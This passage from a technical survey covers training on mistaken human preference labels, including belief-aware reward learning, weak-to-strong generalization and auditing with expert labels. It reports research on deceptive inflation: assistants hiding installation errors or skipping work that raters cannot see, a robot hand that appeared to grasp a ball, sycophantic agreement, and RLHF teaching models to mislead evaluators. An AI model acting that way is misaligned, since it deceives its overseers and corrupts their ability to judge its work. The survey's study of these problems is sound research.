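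Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when raters overestimate the results of a behaviour more than they overestimate those of the best possible behaviour, and the results also look better to them. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

In the opposite problem, overjustification, the assistant acts in a way that makes raters underestimate it less but produces worse results. For example, the installer for NumPy, a Python library, prints nothing when it succeeds. A suspicious rater may take the silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. A PhD student makes the same mistake by spending the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

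If partial information leads training away from the best behaviour, at least one of these two problems must appear. For any behaviour, average appearance minus average value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the best behaviour to one that only looks best raises appearance and lowers value, so the difference grows. That can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result also applies to DPO.

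### Reinterpreting the choices

A trainer who knows $B$ can look for the values $G$ that would make raters with those beliefs choose as they did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with a simulated robot hand from a 2017 experiment. The hand was only in front of a ball, but on video it seemed to be holding the ball, and evaluators approved. If the trainer knows what the evaluators believed, the trainer can treat their approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good and give no credit for hovering in front of it.

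Even a perfect belief model can leave some values undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so raters' choices reveal only a weighted average of the values of success with and without suppression. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with suppressed errors fits the choices as well as the right one, but would teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity.

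They tested belief-aware training on simulated raters whose beliefs and choice probabilities they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four cases. Belief-aware training found the best behaviour in three, but in the fourth the model still hid errors. One of the three successes was luck, since the theory did not determine the best behaviour in that case. In the NumPy example, the model from ordinary training skipped the installation when raters trusted a silent log and printed the long log when they distrusted it. The model from belief-aware training chose the normal quiet installation both times. The paper also constructs a case where some values that fit the raters' choices lead to worse behaviour than ignoring beliefs.

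The same idea applies to the muscle question. Suppose raters add $v$ points for truth and think the myth is true with probability $b$. The myth's expected lead is then $v(2b-1)$. Since 70% of raters choose the myth, this lead must equal $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

| Assumed belief in the myth, $b$ | Implied value of truth, $v$ | Informed raters who would choose the correction |
|---|---|---|
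| 90% | 1.06 | 74% |
| 70% | 2.12 | 89% |
| 55% | 8.47 | almost 100% |
| 10% | −1.06 | 26% |

In the first three rows, a vote for the myth is evidence that raters want the truth. The last row fits the votes just as well but implies that raters dislike the truth, so the trainer has to know whether raters tend to believe the myth or the truth. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the values, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. The size of the errors in the values depends on how informative the choices are. When $b$ is 90%, changing it slightly has little effect on $v$, but when $b$ is near 50%, a slight change alters $v$ greatly.

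This method assumes that the trainer knows the raters' blind spots, but not which answer is better. It also needs a record of what happened. In the software example, the computer can record whether the installation failed. In the muscle example, the trainer learns that raters value truth, but the reward model still has to identify which answer is true. Belief models are therefore better suited to cases where the assistant acts out of the rater's sight than to cases where the rater has a misconception about the world.

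### Simpler models of belief

Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. Each outcome has true feature strengths $\lambda_k$, the rater believes the strengths are $\epsilon_k$, and each feature is worth $R_k$ to the rater. The outcome's value is $\sum_k \lambda_k R_k$, but the rater's score is $\sum_k \epsilon_k R_k$.

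Suppose the features are truth and warmth, and raters assume that every warm answer is true and every cold one false. The trainer can then learn only the combined value of truth and warmth from their choices. Adding questions where the warm answer is obviously false lets the trainer learn the two values separately. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. This holds if the combinations of features that raters believe they see span all the combinations that can occur. Easy questions can therefore help the trainer interpret choices on hard ones, if raters want the same things in both.

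The belief model can be inexact as long as it is complete and "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every set of values and ratings compatible with the true model. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, because human concepts may be simple linear combinations of those features. They have not tested this, and it depends on the pretrained model containing information that raters lack.

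Raters can also misjudge what the assistant can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) compare a short road along a cliff with a longer, safer one. A rater who expects a perfect driver prefers the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive over the edge. A risky choice that wins or loses equal amounts is worth taking only if the trained agent will win more than half the time. The rater therefore needs to judge the agent's ability, and expecting perfection is often worse than expecting its actual ability.

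Dandekar and colleagues found that priming people with information about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The trainer may therefore be able to correct this kind of mistake before collecting labels by telling raters what the agent can do. The trainer is more likely to know that than the answers to every question.

### Letting the model overrule its teacher

A language model trained on physiology textbooks may have learned that muscle doesn't turn into fat, even if its raters believe it does. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how to draw on such knowledge. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to measure what it could achieve. If the small model scores 60%, the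 larger model trained on its labels 75%, and the copy trained on true labels 90%, the larger model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap on a typical language task. An added "confidence loss" raised this to nearly 80%. The original version mixes the teacher's label with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no. For a preference pair, with the student's answer rounded at 50%, it becomes

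$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conf}} = \begin{cases} \ell(z) & \text{if the student agrees with the label } (z \ge 0),\\ (1-\alpha)\,\ell(z) + \alpha\,\ell(-z) & \text{if it disagrees } (z < 0). \end{cases}$$

As before, $z$ is the student's lead for the recorded choice. The second line is the label-smoothing loss with $\alpha$ in place of the flip rate, so the confidence loss smooths only the labels that differ from the student's answer. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training for their largest students, and to 0.5 for the others. At 0.75, the loss on such a label is lowest when the student gives its own answer a probability of 75%. If the student favors the other answer by 2 points, the update toward the label has a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss.

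Like FA-DPO's flip model, the confidence loss reinforces whichever answer the student already ranks first. On the made-up pairs, the outcome depends on that ranking when $\alpha$ reaches 0.75. If the student ranks the true answer first on the misconception pairs, the probability of that answer settles at 83%, although only 30% of raters chose it. If the student ranks the myth first, the probability of the true answer settles at 8%, below the 30% from training without a correction. Under the same training assumptions as before, false answers fall to 2.5% overall in the first case and rise to 18% in the second, compared with 13.6% without a correction.

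In these experiments, Burns and colleagues saw no improvement from generalized cross-entropy, an ordinary noise-robust loss, though they didn't tune it carefully. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when teacher and student were close in size, and its main successes were on yes-or-no language tasks. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the case closest to preference data, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and no method came close to closing it.

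### The same error rate with different errors

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the error rate alone determines how well the student does. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with exactly the same error rate as the small model's labels, but with the errors in different places. The last column gives a rough equivalent among human raters.

| Which labels were wrong | Equivalent among raters |
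|---|---|
| Those the small model got wrong | Ordinary mistakes from limited ability |
| A random selection | Misclicks |
| Those with the longest prompts | Fatigue on long questions |
| Those with the shortest prompts | Rushing through short questions |
| Those the strong model was least sure of | Errors on hard questions |
| Those the strong model got right most confidently | A myth that the model knows to be false |

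"Strong model" here means the large model trained on true labels. The students' results varied widely between these sets, even though the sets were equally good by a simple error count.

With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the signal and the errors had no pattern to learn. With the small model's errors, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to copy its mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this decline. Students learned errors much faster when those errors fell on the longest prompts.

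A simpler experiment separates random errors from systematic ones. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a larger model's internal features, giving teachers only some of the features and students all of them. A student could imitate such a teacher perfectly and hardly improved on it. When the researchers replaced the teacher's labels with randomly flipped ones of the same accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to such a teacher's labels, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the teacher's original accuracy.

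Predictable errors are dangerous because copying them makes the student better at its task, which is to predict labels. In the made-up set, a student that always picks the true answer matches 780 of the 1,000 labels, while one that picks what most people believe matches 860. If the 220 errors were scattered evenly, the first student would still match 780, but the second would match only about 668. Training on the original set therefore rewards the student for learning popular opinion, and more data makes the advantage clearer.

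In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every prompt and asked for the student's. The student could then predict the label by copying the teacher's answer. Ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original prompts. Training with the confidence loss recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80%.

A close parallel occurs in preference data when a user states a misconception and then rates the answers, because the prompt contains the belief that determines the label. Larger student models copied small teacher models' errors less than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to human errors. Large models are trained on a great deal of text about what people believe, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to predict.

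### Deciding which labels to use

The confidence loss uses the student's own predictions for every pair, including pairs where they are no better than guesses. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) first trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. The labels for this training come from comparing the student's answers with the true ones on a different dataset. On the new task, if the student predicts at least an 80% chance that it can answer correctly, its own answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the method keeps the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

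The next table shows accuracy with GPT-2 as the teacher and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B as the student. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA contains questions that need common sense.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, teacher's labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
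| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Student, true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student worse than its teacher, presumably because it reinforced the student's wrong predictions. The selective method avoided this but recovered only 15% of the gap. With a better teacher, Qwen-1.8B, both methods beat ordinary training on BoolQ.

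*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) judges the teacher's labels instead of the student's knowledge. It trains a small network on questions with known answers to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is right. The network then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

For general-knowledge questions, the network was trained on one benchmark and applied to five others. With OLMo2-1B as the teacher and OLMo2-13B as the student, ordinary training on the teacher's labels gave 74.7% accuracy. Selected labels gave 80.9%, and the same number of true labels gave 81.2%. On chess puzzles, the same pair reached only 41.5% with selected labels, compared with 54.5% with true ones. With Qwen3 models, selected chess labels sometimes did better than true ones.

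The selection favours easy puzzles, which can help a smaller student learn but may leave out the cases where raters need correcting. In the made-up set, it would ideally drop the misconception pairs, which lowers false answers to 9.6%, as calculated earlier. The trust network also became less reliable when the task changed format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

A more basic obstacle to using this method with human raters is that they have no activations for a network to read. A trainer could try reading the student's activations instead, but that would be a different method. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

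*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses images to single out errors caused by a misleading feature, which neither of the previous two experiments does. In one dataset, waterbirds appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land in all but 5% of the original training images, so a teacher may learn to judge the bird by its background.

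The student improved on its teacher most reliably when both had the same share of these exceptions in their data. The gain shrank as the two shares moved apart. Surprisingly, when the teacher had learned from biased data, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced its gain, probably because a balanced set contains more images that the teacher labels wrongly.

As a remedy, Liu, Dong and Lei retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using generalized cross-entropy:

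$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, and at $q = 1$ it is the sigmoid loss from the section on single flip rates. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and bias. Mean relative gains on the four datasets ranged from 4.3% to 11.7%. Selecting confident examples raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while changing the loss raised it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

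With a biased teacher, the confident examples included fewer of the exceptions, so the method partly works by discarding images that the teacher was likely to mislabel. This would help with a misconception only if the student were unsure about the mislabeled pairs, because a student that had confidently learned the misconception would keep them.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Evaluation-conditioned training combines both substitutes for the truth. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator's flaws to each training prompt. After training, they describe a stricter evaluator and rely on the model to work out what that evaluator would want.

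In an arithmetic test, a user proposes an answer to a simple addition, and the model says whether it is correct. The evaluator's suggestibility, $s$, varies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing. If the user is right, the model earns at least 1 point for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. When $s$ is evenly spread over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. A model that can't tell the evaluators apart therefore loses no points on average by always agreeing.

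When the model was trained with the descriptions and told at the end that its evaluator had zero suggestibility, it accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the descriptions well in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

The other test used news articles written with known political slants. Naming an unbiased evaluator raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method recovered about half of the loss caused by the slanted data.

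In the arithmetic test, half of the evaluators preferred the truth even when the user was wrong, and the descriptions showed the model which ones did. If all raters believe a myth, no raters prefer the truth about it, and the model would have to infer what an informed rater would want from descriptions of misinformed ones. Neither experiment tests that.

### Where the true answers come in

All these experiments used true labels to measure the results, except the political test, which has no answer key and used an AI grader. Most also used true labels at an earlier stage.

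| Work | True labels in training | True labels in tuning or selection |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | To train the teacher | To compare methods many times, with GPT-4 and about half the language tasks held out |
| Lang, Huang and Li | To train the teacher and, on another dataset, the test of what the student knows | One fixed setting for all tasks |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | To train the trust network | Optionally, to choose how many labels to keep |
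| Liu, Dong and Lei | To train the teacher | To decide which pairs of models to include |
| Harris and colleagues | To calculate the arithmetic reward | None reported |

A teacher trained on true labels is an easier test than a misinformed rater. Its errors come mostly from a lack of ability, whereas raters can get an easy question wrong because they learned the wrong answer. The students had also been pretrained on human text, which often contains the right answers. This helps with the muscle question, but not with questions where most of the text repeats a myth.

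True labels may be needed even to decide whose labels to use. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to learn from. They study students that learn linearly, such as a linear layer on fixed features, and measure squared error. In their main case, the student inherits only the part of a teacher's error that its features can express, in addition to the error it would make even with clean labels.

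In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the student's error with clean labels were 2 and the teachers' error had two parts, of size 4 and 1. The student's error would be 3 if it inherited the smaller part and 6 if it inherited the larger one. A misconception is likely to belong to the inherited part, because a pretrained model can easily represent what people believe.

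Without true labels, the trainer can't tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two worlds that are indistinguishable without the correct answers. Training a student on the first teacher's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Comparing teachers doesn't help, because an error they all share doesn't show up in their disagreements.

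A few clean labels can settle the choice. In this linear setting, the number needed depends on how many differences between the teachers remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has. With three groups of raters, there are at most two such differences.

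## Testing whether the correction worked

Trainers usually judge a model by holding back some of the data and checking how often the model predicts it. In preference data, the held-back labels come from the same raters, so a model scores higher if it shares their mistakes. The table shows how the two models from the earlier comparison, one that follows the majority of raters and one that always prefers the true answer, score on fresh rater labels for the made-up set.

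| Pairs | Majority model agrees with raters | Truthful model agrees with raters | Majority model is right | Truthful model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (800) | 720 | 720 | 800 | 800 |
| Common misconception (200) | 140 | 60 | 0 | 200 |
| All (1,000) | 860 (86%) | 780 (78%) | 800 (80%) | 1,000 (100%) |

A trainer who keeps the model with the better validation score throws away the truthful one. The two models differ only on the misconception pairs. If these make up a share $m$ of the data and have a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the truthful model's lead in validation score is

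$$m\,(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.2 \times (1 - 1.4) = -0.08.$$

The truthful model's lead is negative whenever $\varepsilon$ is above one half, so a larger validation set only makes the trainer more confident in the wrong choice. The trainer can't detect the problem from the truthful model's score of 78%, because the model would score the same if the errors were scattered evenly.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) measured this effect on a simpler task, labelling parts of speech in tweets. Both experts and crowdworkers had labelled the words. The researchers put increasing numbers of human mistakes into both the training and the test labels. With the harder kinds of mistake, the model's score on the noisy test labels appeared to rise while its accuracy on the expert labels fell steadily. Flipping labels uniformly at random did little harm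 to its accuracy on the expert labels.

Asking raters to judge the finished model has the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised human approval by 6 to 14 points across three set-ups but barely raised correctness. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%.

A better test needs correct answers from somewhere other than the raters.

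| Test | Source of the correct answers | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Injected flips | The original labels, presumed clean | Whether the method undoes errors of the injected kind |
| Relabelled data | Experts or another model | How much the natural errors cost, if the new labels are right |
| Checkable questions | A proof, a program's tests or an answer key | Whether the model prefers true answers on such questions |
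| Sandwiching | Experts, who only score the result | Whether the whole procedure works without expert help |

### Flips added on purpose

In most of the tests described so far, researchers deliberately flipped some labels and scored the model on labels they had left alone. This is easy to do, and the researchers know exactly which labels they changed. *PORT* (2026), a recent method that reweights individual tokens, was still tested this way, with 40% of labels flipped. One version of the test flips every label with the same probability. The other, which the paper calls systematic, ties the flip rate to the score gap between the answers under a Bradley–Terry model. If that rate is the chance that the lower-scoring answer wins, it never exceeds one half, so the higher-scoring answer is still more likely to be labeled the winner on every pair.

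The original labels may contain errors too. Suppose a researcher starts with the made-up set and flips 40% of its labels at random. On the misconception pairs, the share of wrong labels falls from 70% to 54%, because many flips turn a wrong label into a right one. A method that undoes every flip brings the share back to 70% and gets a perfect score for recovery.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a serious case of the same problem in mathematics training. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. Training on the remaining answers, which really were wrong, lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark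 by 9%.

### Why success on injected flips doesn't carry over

Even with a clean starting set, the injected flips may not resemble the mistakes people make. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested this on CIFAR-10N, the photographs mentioned earlier. They compared the human labels with synthetic ones that confused the same classes, such as trucks and cars, at the same rates. On the noisiest version, ordinary training was 9 points less accurate with the human errors, and ten of the eleven methods did worse with them. The gap was small on a harder set with 100 classes, where five of the eleven methods did slightly better with human errors. But in that set, the most common label for some classes, including pine trees and shrews, was wrong.

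Human errors are harder to detect than random label flips. Chong and colleagues found that random flips produced unusually high losses, while the losses on human errors overlapped with those on correct labels. A method that discards or reverses high-loss labels therefore finds many random flips but misses many human errors.

*NoiseBench* (2024), which tests models that pick out names in text, reports that models memorized real errors immediately but simulated ones only after a delay. FA-DPO's warm-up depends on such a delay. No method in *NoiseBench* worked best on every type of real error, and all fell far short of what the paper estimates is possible.

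*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) proposes injecting human-like errors that depend on an example's features. For preference data, a researcher could go further and flip 70% of the labels on a few chosen topics, which would at least create pairs where most of the labels are wrong. These errors would still be easier to correct than a real myth, because the myth probably appears in the language model's pretraining data, and no one has written text defending the random flips.

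Datasets in which most labels are wrong do occur naturally. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the simulator's reward 60% and 55% of the time in two datasets of a simulated pen-handling task. Some of those raters may have wanted something the reward didn't measure, so some of the contradictions may not be mistakes.

### Relabelled data and checkable questions

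Relabelling keeps the natural errors in the training data and supplies better labels to compare them with. Zhu and Kang took 600 items from a dataset of questions that people had translated into database queries. One researcher proposed a correction, a second verified it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. Models trained on the original version were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. If a noise correction works, a model trained with it on the original labels should be nearly as accurate as one trained on the corrected labels.

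Having a model do the relabelling is cheaper, but the test then measures agreement with that model. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) made CHH-RLHF, a cleaned version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, by asking GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better and keeping only the pairs on which at least three verdicts agreed. On the cleaned mixed test set, the accuracy of existing reward models ranged from 46% to 80%. Repeating the question removes pairs on which GPT-4 is inconsistent, but keeps any mistake it makes consistently.

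Other work gives reason to worry about consistent mistakes. *DeDPO* (2026) compared a model's image preferences with people's and found that the disagreements followed identifiable patterns rather than being random. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that two models can agree and still disagree with a domain expert.

Questions with checkable answers don't need a judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes PPE, a benchmark with two parts. The first has 16,000 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the second has pairs from exams and similar tests with known answers. A trainer can run both before and after a correction. If the correction works on misconceptions, the score on known answers should rise, and the score on human votes may well fall, as it does from 86% to 78% in the table above. A fall on human votes alone is therefore not a reason to reject the correction.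 However, exam questions rarely touch the myths that raters believe, so a model can improve on the exams without improving on the myths.

### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, people who lack expertise supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more still judge the outcome. The experts can't help along the way. Applied to noisy preferences, it would work like this:

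1. Non-experts label the pairs.
2. The trainer picks a noise model, its settings and a stopping point without seeing any expert labels.
3. Experts score the finished model and compare it with one trained on their own labels.

If the trainer adjusts the flip rate after seeing the score on the expert labels, those labels have become training data, and the next round needs new ones.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind, in a relaxed form. Non-experts answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and an answer key stood in for the experts.

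| Accuracy | Exam questions | Reading questions, 5-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The combination did better than either of its parts, but high confidence did not reliably indicate a correct answer. When the group's combined vote on the exam questions was as confident as the scale allowed, it was still wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a trainer in the real situation. They also left out one unusually able participant from each task.

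In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), non-experts guided a model in writing website specifications, but language models played most of these users and did most of the scoring. Simulated users may not hold the false beliefs that real people do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for misconceptions. On ten scientific and technical topics, the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read two models arguing opposite sides. After they heard a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. A trainer can use this kind of test to find out whether better labels are possible before trying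 to repair bad ones.

### Sampling for an audit

A trainer with a real dataset and a limited budget for experts can still audit a correction, provided the sample contains enough of the right pairs. Suppose the corrected model is wrong on 30% of the misconception pairs. If an expert verifies 100 of those pairs, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 9 \text{ points}.$$

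A random 100 from the whole dataset would contain only about 20 misconception pairs, and the margin on those would be about 20 points. The trainer could then say only that the error rate lies somewhere between 10% and 50%. Reaching 100 misconception pairs by random sampling would take about 500 checks. A workable procedure is:

1. Before looking at any results, list the topics where most raters may be wrong. The earlier test on mixed pairs is one source, and lists of common myths are another.
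2. Draw a random sample from each suspected topic and another from everything else.
3. Have experts label the sample without seeing the raters' choices or the model's.
4. Report the error rate for each group, before and after the correction.

Scoring both versions of the model on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison than scoring them on separate samples. If the correction fixes 25 of 100 pairs and spoils 5, it has cut the error rate by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Two separate samples of 100, with error rates of 50% and 30%, would give a margin of about 13 points.

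The overall error rate has to weight each group by its share of the dataset. Suppose misconception pairs make up 20% of the dataset and easy pairs make up the other 80%. With 30 errors in 100 misconception pairs and 2 in 100 easy pairs, the unweighted average is 16%, but the rate for the whole dataset is $0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 7.6\%$.

The sample from the remaining pairs can catch myths that nobody thought to list, but not reliably. Finding no errors in 100 checks is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 3%, the bound Zhu and Kang give for one of their own checks. If an unlisted myth affects 1% of pairs, a random sample of 100 will contain no affected pairs 37% of the time.

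Using a model to choose which labels to recheck saves work but can hide the errors that matter most. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a model to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, then asked five crowdworkers about each one they checked. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. But a model that has learned a myth will flag correct labels, as with the cleaning methods discussed earlier, and crowdworkers who believe the myth will agree that those labels are wrong. Even without a myth, the result depends on who checks. When Chong and colleagues rechecked 1,310 flagged film reviews with stricter screening of workers, the number of apparent errors fell from 725 to 541.

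### When nobody can verify the answers

For some questions, no expert can say which answer is right, so the trainer can only test the correction on checkable questions and assume it works as well on the rest. The evidence for that assumption is thin. Carro and colleagues tested it by asking people about a related question after a debate. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. They call this transfer, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

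In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weak models to label stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, where a program could check every label. Adding a critic improved the labels in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. They present transfer to harder-to-check subjects only as a hypothesis. The weak-to-strong experiments also suggest that success may not transfer, since a network that judged labels well on one kind of question became less reliable when the format changed.

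A trainer can test whether the correction transfers to new topics, but only to topics that experts can check. The trainer sets aside several of these topics, tunes the correction on the others, and measures the error rate on each topic set aside. If the correction helps on nine of ten unfamiliar topics, that is some reason to trust it on an eleventh. The evidence is weaker if experts can't check the eleventh, because whatever makes it too hard for them may also change the mistakes raters make.

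Partial knowledge can help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can't identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has $K$ options and the expert rules out a random wrong one. A model that is wrong picks that option with probability $1/(K-1)$, so if the expert rules out a share $c$ of the model's answers, its accuracy is

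$$1 - (K-1)\,c.$$

With four options and 10% of answers ruled out, accuracy is 70%. The margin of error on 100 questions is about 18 points, twice the margin with ordinary labels. The method has no advantage on a single preference pair, because ruling out one answer identifies the other as better.

### Training on verified labels or auditing with them

Each verified label can be used either to train the model or to measure it. The first few should go to measurement, because reversing the labels on a group where most raters were right would do great harm. In the made-up set, 50 checks on the misconception pairs are enough to tell whether most raters were wrong. More checks would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't change the decision, so later labels are more useful for training.

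If a group is small enough, experts can label all of it. This works better than reversing the labels and doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate. Zhu and Kang's 600 items suggest that small sets of corrected labels can help in practice too. But in their mathematics experiments with 50% wrong answers, none of the improved algorithms did noticeably better than the basic one.

A trainer can also use each verified label for both training and testing by splitting the labels into five parts, training on four, scoring on the fifth and rotating. This takes five training runs, which is practical for a reward model but often not for a large language model. When five runs are impractical, the trainer has to set some labels aside for the audit at the start and keep them out of every decision about the correction.
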